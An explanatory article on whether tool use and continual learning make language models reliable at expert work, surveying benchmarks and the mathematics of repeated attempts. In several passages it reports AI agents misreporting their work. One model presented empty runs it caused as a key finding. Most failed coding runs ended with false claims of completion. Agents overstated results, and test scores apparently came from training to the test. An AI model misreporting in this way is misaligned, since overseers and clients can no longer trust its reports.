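# Will continual training and added tools make language models reliable at expert work?

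## What do added tool modules and continual training change in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, a contract or half a spreadsheet, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and firms now give them work that used to go to accountants, lawyers and engineers. The models score near the top of many expert-level tests, but experts would still reject or correct much of what they produce. People often propose two remedies, which act on different parts of the system. One is to connect the model to outside programs such as search engines, calculators and databases. The other is to continue training it after its release.

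### Training, release and context

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn its input into those probabilities. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the computed probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. In symbols, it reduces the loss

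$$L = -\sum_j \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}),$$

where θ stands for the weights and x_j for the j-th token of the text. Nobody types rules into the weights. Whatever a model can do with contract law or bookkeeping comes out of a great many small shifts of this kind. Developers then refine the model with further rounds of training on particular tasks, a stage known as post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international report of that name, capability gains increasingly come from this stage.

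After the developer releases the model, its weights are frozen, and using the model does not change them. The context, meaning the text and data the model can read while it works on a task, differs from one use to the next.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the consequence for programmers who build on Claude. The interface is stateless, so the caller sends the whole conversation again with every new message. A chatbot that seems to remember the start of a long chat is rereading it. Anthropic has begun testing an option that keeps the conversation on its own servers, but this only spares the caller from resending old messages, and a thread expires five minutes after the last request. Contexts also have a maximum length, which a big project exceeds. VentureBeat quotes an Anthropic blog post on long-running agents: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

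Suppose a firm buys a machine for $48,000 and asks a model for the depreciation schedule, the table that spreads the cost over the machine's years of use. The firm's rule is to subtract a tenth of the price as expected resale value and spread the rest evenly over eight years, which gives $5,400 a year. The model instead spreads the full price over five years and writes $9,600. The bookkeeper explains the rule, and the model produces a correct schedule. The next morning, in a new session about a new machine, the model uses five years again, because the correction was only in the first session's context and didn't change the model's weights.

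### One tool call, step by step

A tool is an external program that the model can call. The calling needs a go-between, because a model only produces text. In Anthropic's *How tool use works* the point reads: "The model never runs anything on its own." The go-between is the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls, stores its notes and decides what enters its context. With a calculator, a call for the machine above goes like this:

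1. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the calculator: its name, its purpose and the form its input must take.
2. The model writes a request in place of an answer. As Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, a request has an identifier, the name of the tool and the input, here (48000 − 4800) / 8.
3. The harness reads the request, runs the calculator and gets 5,400.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation, under the same identifier, and sends everything back to the model.
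5. The model continues from this longer context. It writes either another request, in which case the loop repeats, or the finished schedule.

No weight changes anywhere in the loop. The 5,400 reaches the model as a few more tokens to read.

Search works the same way, with a query as the input and passages of text as the result. Retrieval means finding relevant documents and placing them in the context before the model answers. A harness can also do this unasked, before the model writes anything. Other tools act on the world, for example by sending an email or updating a record. An agent is a model in a harness that takes a series of actions to complete a task. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, also place the model and the harness inside the agent, and the files, applications and records it works on outside. They treat verification, the check of the result against what the requester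 asked for, as a separate element, which a program, a person or another model may carry out.

Two agents with the same model can therefore behave quite differently, and a harness that works well for one model may work badly for the next. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers built context resets into the harness. The article warns that such fixes rest on assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

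### Tools, notes and weights

After release, then, a system can change in three places: the tools in its harness, the notes it stores, and the weights. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of connected professional assignments on which the best agent cleared under half the levels, give a general rule for learning after release:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

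Here θ_n is the weights after n updates. The stored state s_n is whatever the system keeps outside the weights, such as notes or saved procedures. The experience e_n is the raw material of the update: what the agent did, what came back from its tools, what a reviewer objected to. U_n is the procedure that turns all this into new weights, a new stored state, or both. For a frozen model the rule shrinks to

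$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1}).$$

Taking notes changes the system around the model but leaves the model's weights the same. Suppose the bookkeeper's correction is e_n. An agent that takes notes adds one line to s: "Machines: subtract 10% of price, spread the rest evenly over 8 years." The next morning the harness copies the line into the context, where the same model that got the schedule wrong the day before reads it like any other text.

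Tools are harder to classify under this rule. Zhao and colleagues hold the harness design fixed in their tests and give it a separate symbol, so a calculator that an engineer installs is a change to the design rather than a result of experience. If an agent revises its own tools in response to feedback, they count the revision as a change in s. A single tool call whose result isn't stored changes neither θ nor s, so repeated use of a calculator doesn't by itself make later uses any better. Adding tools to a system is therefore different from getting it to learn, although a product may well do both.

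The update rule does not guarantee improvement, because storing a wrong note also counts as an update. Continual learning, in the sense that matters for expert work, means improving from experience after release while keeping earlier abilities, through changed weights, stored notes or both.

### Three repairs for one wrong rule

What would each route do for the firm with the machine?

The model correctly divided 48,000 by 5 to get 9,600, but it chose the wrong numbers to divide. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors, so it would have given the same result. A tool that searches the firm's accounting manual could correct the mistake if the manual states the rule, the model runs the search, and the search returns the right page.

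A note works from the next session on, anyone can read it, and somebody can update it by editing one line when the firm moves from eight years to ten. Products already work this way. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a writing service that pulls a publisher's editorial principles and the user's own voice from memory, scores each draft against them and returns only the drafts that score high enough. A note's weakness is that the harness has to bring it into the context at the right moment, and the model has to apply it to cases it doesn't mention, such as a machine the firm bought in November or sold after three years.

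Fine-tuning means further training an existing model's weights on chosen data or tasks. The firm would collect, say, a few hundred corrected schedules and train the model until the correct entries became the probable ones. The firm's rules then don't have to be in the context, and the model may also learn from the examples how the firm treats the November purchase, which nobody ever wrote down. But the rule is now stored somewhere among billions of weights, so when eight years become ten, the firm has to train the model again instead of editing a line. That training can damage other abilities, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

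Control over the weights also matters, and for most commercial models the developer holds them. Some developers now revise them often. 心月 (2026), in *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景*, reported that Volcano Engine, the cloud business of the Chinese company ByteDance, planned two to four updates a month for its model Doubao-Seed-Evolving. But each update goes to every customer at once, so it is a poor way to teach the model one firm's depreciation policy.

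### Early work on modules and on sequential training

Both remedies are older than the current products. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the company AI21 Labs, addressed two limits of trained language models. They could not contain information such as today's exchange rate or a company's client list, and they could not do long sums reliably. The paper described a router that sent each input to the most suitable of a set of modules, some of them neural networks and others ordinary programs such as a calculator or a currency converter. If no module suited the input, the router sent it to the general language model. Adding a module meant retraining only the router, so new abilities could not degrade old ones.

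They tested how well a language model passes arithmetic problems to a calculator. After training only on one-digit problems, their system got every addition right up to nine digits and at least 98% of multiplications. GPT-3, a large model of the time without a calculator, got 80% of three-digit additions right and 9% of five-digit ones. But a version of their system trained only on numbers written as digits scored 16% when the same kind of question spelled the numbers out. The calculator made no mistakes, so every error in these experiments, as with the $9,600 schedule, came from passing it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation.

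In MRKL a separate router made the choice of tool. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, moved the choice into the model itself. They took GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, and had it scatter possible tool calls through ordinary web text. They ran all the calls and kept a call only if

$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau.$$

L⁺ is the loss on the words that follow when the model can read the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with a call whose result is left out. The team kept a call if L⁺ was lower than L⁻ by at least the threshold τ, meaning that the result made the rest of the text easier to predict. A call that looked up the length of the Nile scored well when it came just before the text stated that length. A calculator call on "85 patients (23%)" that divided 85 by 23 scored below zero, as it should, since the quotient means nothing.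 The team then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls in place, so that it would write such calls itself.

On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, plain GPT-J got 7.5% right. The fine-tuned model got 14.8% with its tool calls switched off and 40.4% with them on, while GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, got 14.0%. Most of the gain came from the calculator and a smaller part from the training. The model called the calculator on nearly every problem across three such test sets, so most of its failures on the other 60% presumably came from choosing the wrong calculation.

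These models are tiny by current standards. Toolformer could not feed one tool's output into another or refine a search, whereas the loop in the numbered steps above can run through many calls. The idea of training a model to use tools has lasted, though, and the resulting skill is stored in the model's weights. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, and reports that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

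Research on sequential training is older. Zhao and colleagues begin their history of it in 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network trained on one task after another can lose what it learned from the first when it learns the second, because both use the same weights. In the 1990s researchers set a broader aim, that earlier learning should make later learning easier. Around 2016 and 2017 they introduced many methods for protecting old abilities in deep networks, including replaying old examples during new training and adding new parts to the network for new tasks. Stored notes, which came later, depend on a model that can pick up a task from what it reads. Researchers demonstrated this ability on a large scale in 2020, and from 2023 agents began to save lessons and procedures from one attempt for use in the next.

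### What closing the gap would mean

A higher benchmark score is easy to produce, but the bookkeeper learns little from it. A system is reliable at expert work if an expert would accept its work without correction, time after time. It can use tools, notes and extra training to meet this standard, because the firm is buying the output of the whole system, but it can't rely on a person to repair the schedule afterwards.

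"Without correction" is a strict standard. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, a submission passes only if it meets every item on an expert-written checklist, and the checklists average about 27 items. A system that met each item with 99% probability, independently, would pass about 76% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true pass rate would be somewhat higher. A human expert may also accept a clumsy heading that a checklist would fail, or reject a report over a fault that nobody thought to list.

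Getting the work right time after time is harder still. Suppose the firm owns 400 machines and the system gets 95% of their schedules right. Twenty are wrong, and because nobody knows which twenty, the bookkeeper has to check all 400.

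## How large is the gap between benchmark scores and accepted expert work?

The same model can score near 100% on one expert-level test and near 20% on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists scores of 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored much lower on the tests in the announcement that look more like office work: 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long professional tasks, 41.4% on AutomationBench, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks.

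Two outside tests come closer to paid work. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, gave the model some of its own staff's tasks, and the results met 65% of the group's grading criteria. The model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of projects that freelancers had already done for paying clients. That figure comes from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

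| Test | What GPT-6 Astra had to produce | What the percentage counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | the answer to a mathematics problem | problems solved | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | the answer to a science question | questions answered correctly | 96.0% |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | for example a graphic, a short report or an experiment | rubric criteria met, on average | 65% |
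| Remote Labor Index | a complete freelance project | projects at least as good as the professional's | about 21% |

Subtracting 21 from 97.6 doesn't give the size of the gap, because the benchmarks measure different things. FrontierMath counts solved problems and the Remote Labor Index counts acceptable projects, while Epoch's 65% is an average over individual criteria. A piece of work can meet most of its criteria and still be unusable.

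### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch's test grew out of a smaller trial. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave some of his regular tasks to the best agents of the time, partly because the usual benchmarks all seemed to be hitting the same bottlenecks. The agents failed every task, but Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger October 2026 version. Epoch researchers Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham chose 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Six leading models each got a workspace, a Google account, and about the context a new hire would get. They had one attempt per task and no human help. Human graders applied Epoch's own standards, according to *Kelly Hong*,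 Epoch AI's page on the lead researcher's work.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place at 65%, where 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a human had submitted it. The models therefore met 65% of the criteria without finishing a single task to Epoch's standard. The researchers also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the criteria that the models met may have been the easier ones.

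In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other language models. It set their token budget, the cap on how much text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup, but GPT-6 Astra presented the empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do. An experiment like this can satisfy many criteria (the code runs, the totals add up) and still be worse than useless, because readers could mistake its false main conclusion for a real result.

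Other failures were matters of taste. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still crammed so much into one graphic that it no longer communicated anything, while a human designer given the same task drew a clean, simple chart. In general, the leading models did well at coding and data analysis but badly at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

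Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is good evidence that models can cross the threshold. But if Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models have learned to do, the average score on the remaining tasks could stay at 65% for years while the group hands more of its work to models.

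*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of the six models it covered met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then topped Epoch's index of general capabilities.

Eleven tasks from one research group are too few and too narrow to represent expert work in general. The standard is also demanding, because managers revise human drafts too, and a new hire with one attempt and nobody to ask might fall short on some of these tasks. But the people who set the tasks do this work every week and wanted to hand some of it off, so they are better judges of what is acceptable than most benchmark graders.

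### Work that is almost finished

Epoch's two ways of counting give very different results on 11 tasks. The Apodex Team (2026), in *FrontierChallenge*, applied both to a larger set, 97 scientific workflows in fields such as quantum chemistry, materials characterization and life science. Each workflow comes with fixed data, the necessary software and a list of everything the agent must hand in, typically code, tables, figures and a report that all agree with one another. The agent does not have to come up with the research question. A grading program gives submission i a score s_i between 0 and 100, and the team reports two numbers:

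$$\text{Average score} = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97} s_i, \qquad \text{Pass rate} = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97} \mathbb{1}[s_i \ge 99.9].$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold is slightly below 100 because a language model judges some criteria three times, and averaging the three results can slightly lower a perfect score.

The team tested twelve models in three harnesses. Average scores ran from 67.5 to 87.9, and pass rates from 3.1% to 20.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-6 Astra, had the highest average and completed 20 of the 97 workflows. From these figures one can work out how good its failures were:

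$$\frac{97 \times 87.9 - 20 \times 100}{77} \approx 85.$$

The 77 submissions that failed scored about 85 on average, so most of them were probably close to complete. In electrochemistry the best average was 94.9, yet no system passed any of the six tasks. In analytical chemistry the best average was 87.6 and the best pass rate was 4%, or one task in 23. As with the 27-item checklists of the *Continual Learning Exam*, small chances of missing each requirement add up over a whole task.

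Nearly finished work is very useful if its author points out what is missing, but the agents mostly didn't. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, 75.5% of failed runs ended with the agent claiming that the work was complete. A scientist who reads only the closing message therefore can't reliably tell the fifth of runs that were finished from the rest.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) had agents look for a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. As the subtitle suggests, the agents also tended to overstate their results.

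The pass rates in *FrontierChallenge* are probably slightly lower than the share of work a human supervisor would accept, since a supervisor might accept a small formatting fault that fails the automatic grader. The rates also vary widely with difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 39.1% of the tasks that the team classed as medium and 14.9% of the hard ones. All twelve models tested predate GPT-6 Astra.

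Newer models still score low on hard tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as law, chip design and quantitative trading, which the consultancy SemiAnalysis launched on November 1. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By the end of November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. Some of the shortfall is unrelated to ability, because safety filters block some of the work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, and the legal and financial tasks give no partial credit. SemiAnalysis also wanted the test to leave room for future models to improve, so the 19.3% score is a poor guide to how often GPT-6.2 Astra would fail at a lawyer's or analyst's ordinary tasks.

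### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index has the longest record of the work-based tests, and clients, not researchers, chose its tasks. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled 240 projects that freelancers had sold on Upwork, from 3D models and architectural plans to video, audio and data analysis. Scale puts the median project at around 11.5 hours of human work and $200. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives averages of 29 hours and $600, which are higher because of a few very long jobs.

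An agent gets the client's brief and input files and has to deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
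| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figure is from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported it as 16.1% at the time. The November figure is from the Anthropic announcement that gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 21% and Claude Opus 5.5's as about 21%.

Part of the rise came from changes to the harness. Brand and Burnham recount that in the first evaluations, agents had one hour per project, even for a 60-hour animation job, and a computer with little of the relevant software. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor where the task called for one. The Center had also added a second agent as a critic, because the working agents tended to overrate their own work. The critic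 opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it judged it acceptable or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both better models and better conditions, because the Center compared its July results with the older models' existing scores. Two comparisons suggest that better models account for much of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, even though it was tested after an earlier round of improvements had provided more software and more time. In July, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, although both ran in Claude Code with the critic. Fable 5's larger budget may have helped it a little, but the Center had set both models' caps high enough for most projects to finish without reaching them.

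Some of the remaining failures fall well short of acceptable work. One July project required a 3D model and photorealistic images of a client's engagement ring with a different center stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but close inspection showed that the prongs were crudely simplified and rounded. The Center considered the ring unfit to deliver, along with the two other Fable 5 projects on display, an animated advertisement and a bathroom redesign.

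When the Center grouped the projects by how many hours the human professional had needed, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased, even though a longer job has more places to go wrong. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, both of which a skilled person does quickly. A client therefore can't use the length of a job to guess whether the AI will manage it.

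At a rate of 41.3%, Fable 5.2 would return acceptable work on about two in five of a client's projects, and the client would have to inspect every result. That is a large gap, but the best model four months earlier produced acceptable work less than half as often, so any figure for the gap goes out of date quickly.

### Evidence that the gap is smaller

*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that expert work in finance does not score 100% on rubrics, which is the best argument against taking Epoch's 65% at face value. The Alibaba Cloud team collected 1,723 documents that practitioners in 57 financial occupations had written for their work. A language model then extracted the standards that recurred in at least 60% of an occupation's documents and turned them into rubrics with about 43 criteria each. On 20 tasks from 20 occupations, the professionals' own documents averaged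 73.7 points out of 100. Three AI systems averaged 70.3, 70.2 and 69.6, and the 95% confidence intervals of all four averages overlapped.

If documents that professionals wrote for actual use earn about 74, a score of 70 may well be decent work. Epoch defined 100% as the level it expects of an employee, so the two scales differ, but *FinProBench* suggests that the 30 points missing from a rubric score of 70 aren't necessarily all errors.

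However, the result doesn't show that the AI systems were as good as the professionals. With only 20 tasks, the intervals are wide and could easily include a real human lead. The rubrics also apply to every task in an occupation, so they mostly cover what documents of that kind should contain. The depreciation schedule with the wrong number of years would have all the right columns and headings, so it would earn most of the points on a general rubric for depreciation schedules. Language models also did the grading, and the Center for AI Safety has found that such graders can score new models far too high.

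GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a price quote for medical equipment or compiling an insurance investigator's report. Each task takes a professional about seven hours. Human experts compare an AI's output with a human's and pick the better one or declare a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%, while no model had scored above about 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

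Models of the same generation matched professionals about three times in four on GDPval and one time in 25 on Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham's review of both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents, helps explain the difference. GDPval mostly asks for research and writing, delivered as text and Office files. Remote Labor Index mostly asks for visual or audio work, and models were generally weaker with images, video and 3D software than with text. The low automation rate on Remote Labor Index therefore partly reflects trouble with design software rather than a lack of expert knowledge, and that trouble matters less to an accounting firm than to an architect.

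APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, complicates this explanation. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. They take an expert only about two hours, and roughly nine in ten require just a written answer, yet the best score in February was 30%. One likely reason is that the agent has to find the relevant documents in a file system full of duplicates, half-finished projects and papers about other clients. But Mercor also used language models to make the tasks harder, and the harness gave the agent 79 tools to manage by itself, so Brand and Burnham suspect that a simpler setup would have scored higher.

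Winning a comparison is also a weaker achievement than producing work that needs no correction. The podcast newsletter Justified Posteriors points out that human experts on GDPval agreed about which output was better only about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so a good part of any win rate is taste. Among the comparisons that the AI lost, 2.7% involved what the newsletter calls a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. A win rate counts these the same as losses over a slightly duller memo, though they would matter more to an employer.

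### Why high scores overstate what models can deliver

Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. Many benchmarks compare new models with old ones rather than with people, so a record score may still be below a professional's. Test makers also favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on benchmarks.

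Ease of grading determines which tasks are included in a test. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but no program can reliably assess whether a chart is too cluttered or an experiment was worth running. Epoch found the models weakest at this kind of judgment.

AI graders can't yet replace human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models, for which it gave about the same overall rate as the human evaluators. On newer models its rates were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking which ones are ahead.

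GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign shows how a judge can be misled. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was a misshapen block without textures. To notice this, the judge has to open the 3D file in the proper software and look around, which is the kind of task AI agents are still bad at.

Training to the test is harder to prove. The best evidence here comes from Mercor, which wrote additional GDPval-style tasks and kept them private. Every one of five leading models did worse on these than on the public tasks:

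| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 goes from last place on the public tasks to first on the private ones. Harder private tasks could produce a drop like this without any training to the test, but they would probably leave the models in roughly the same order. The other four models seem to have made gains on the public tasks that do not carry over to new ones, whether or not their developers intended it.

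Even a fair test with expert graders usually provides a more complete brief than the job does. If somebody turned the depreciation schedule into a benchmark task, they would have to write the firm's rule into the prompt to make it gradable, and any current model would then get the right figure. On the job, the model failed because it didn't know about the rule and didn't ask, and the benchmark version wouldn't test for that. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply all the necessary information in the prompt and attached files, except for some GDPval tasks where the model can find the rest by searching the web. This is fairly realistic for freelance work, since an outside contractor seldom knows much about the client, but it isn't realistic for an employee's work.

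Task descriptions leave out many professional standards. Wang and colleagues note that analysts' reports on shares always include a section on risks, although task descriptions don't mention one. The team also compared its rubrics, which were drawn from real documents, with ones that a language model had written from the task prompt alone. In 30 conventional occupations the two kinds did about equally well, at 90.7% and 89.2%. In 27 more specialized ones, the rubrics from real documents reached 99.1% and the prompt-only rubrics 78.0%. In training, a model has evidently picked up the unwritten standards for common kinds of work but not for unusual roles, where a test whose criteria come only from the prompt will pass work that a practitioner would send back.

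The work-based tests also leave out complications of real jobs. All three benchmarks in Brand and Burnham's review give the model one prompt and take one set of outputs, whereas people at work go back and forth about what the client wants. The test makers remove confidential and personal data, which tends to make the material simpler, and no company policy or strategy constrains the answer. About 5% of the GDPval tasks ask for an analysis of a period that was in the future when the tasks were written but has since passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened. Epoch's own test is messier and more realistic, but it too allowed no questions to colleagues and no second draft. One of the hosts of Justified Posteriors argues that much knowledge work consists of coordinating with other people, which no test of finished documents can measure.

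The one-shot format probably makes the models look worse in some ways as well as better in others. A model that could ask one question about Epoch's house style might have drawn a better chart, and a real client would usually have answered.

For these reasons, Brand and Burnham don't expect a perfect score on all three benchmarks to mean that the professions they cover have been automated. They expect a change more like the one in programming, where people do less of the execution and more planning, delegating and checking. Epoch's chart-making has already changed in this way. The model draws the charts, but somebody presumably still checks them before publication, because they are acceptable only most of the time.

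## Why do models fail at tasks they can sometimes do?

A model can draw an acceptable chart in one run and a bad one in the next partly because it picks each token with some randomness, based on the probabilities it has computed. Two runs on the same input can therefore diverge at any word, and from then on each run builds on different text. A single success proves that the model can do the task, but it is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

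### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Let p be the probability that a model succeeds at a particular task in one attempt. If the attempts don't influence one another, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \mathbb{E}\left[p^k\right],$$

where 𝔼 is the average over all tasks in the test. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With one attempt they are the same number, the ordinary score. With more attempts pass@k goes up and pass^k goes down.

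Nobody can observe p directly, so testers run each task n times and count the successes c. *τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k, estimates both quantities from these counts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

Suppose a model gets five of six runs right and k is 4. Of the 15 ways to choose four runs, five leave out the failure, so pass^4 for this task is one third. Pass@4 is 1, since any four runs include a success.

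Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the right measure when something can recognize the correct attempt, as a proof checker can in mathematics. A firm without such a test has to take whichever attempt it gets, so pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is more informative. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts an early result on τ-bench's retail tasks, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt but 25% of the time on all eight.

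### What the arithmetic of compounding leaves out

A model with a 95% chance of success on each attempt gets four in a row with probability

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81.$$

This is correct if every task has the same 95% chance. But a score of 95% is normally an average over tasks. A model that always solves 95 of 100 tasks and never solves the other five also scores 95%, and its pass^4 is 95% too. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, so 81% is the lowest possible pass^4 for a 95% average. The difference matters to the bookkeeper, who could learn which machines the second model gets wrong and do those by hand.

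An AI's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome. METR, a research organization, has measured how AI agents perform on software tasks of different lengths. Its original statistical model treats all attempts at tasks of equal length as independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call this assumption "certainly wrong" in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, they found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Some failures are completely stable. On one type of decision in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents never got a task fully right three times in a row.

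The same multiplication is common for work with many steps. If each of twenty steps goes right 99% of the time, the whole task does so with probability

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this into a model of METR's early results. Measure a task by the time t that a person needs for it, and suppose every minute carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. The success rate is then

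$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with an h of eight hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes.

The 82% figure may be too low because it counts corrected mistakes as failures. An agent might, for example, make a wrong entry in step 3 and correct it in step 9. The figure may also be too high, because one mistake can cause others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that having its own earlier errors in context made a model more likely to make further errors, and that telling it to check its work didn't fully remove the effect. Newer models may be less affected. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the effect appeared in models that answer without reasoning first, while Qwen3 in its reasoning mode remained fairly stable after 100 turns.

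METR's data didn't quite fit a constant risk either. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% length, where Ord's formula predicts about three. In a later article, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that the risk probably falls as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that the risk falls within a task. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half hard, each with its own constant risk. Attempts at the hard tasks mostly fail early, so most of the attempts that remain are at easy tasks. The average risk across the remaining attempts therefore falls, even though the risk within each task stays the same.

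Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short and a long task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through 100 chains of simple calculations, eight times each. When a chain had 24 steps, the model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it did so in only 573. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused the largest part of the drop. A code interpreter would do these calculations without error, and bigger models would do better unaided. But the experiment shows the risk of measuring a step's success rate in isolation and multiplying it to estimate the success rate of a longer task, where the 99% may not hold.

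For a finished document the equivalent calculation concerns the items on a rubric. If each of twenty items is right 97% of the time, a perfect document has probability

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54.$$

Errors cluster here too, because the items in one document share sources and assumptions. Using the wrong number of years in a depreciation schedule makes the annual charge, every closing balance and the end date wrong. If we don't assume that errors are independent, the 97% figure implies only that the chance of a perfect document is between 40%, if no two errors ever fall in the same document, and 97%, if a document with any error has every item wrong.

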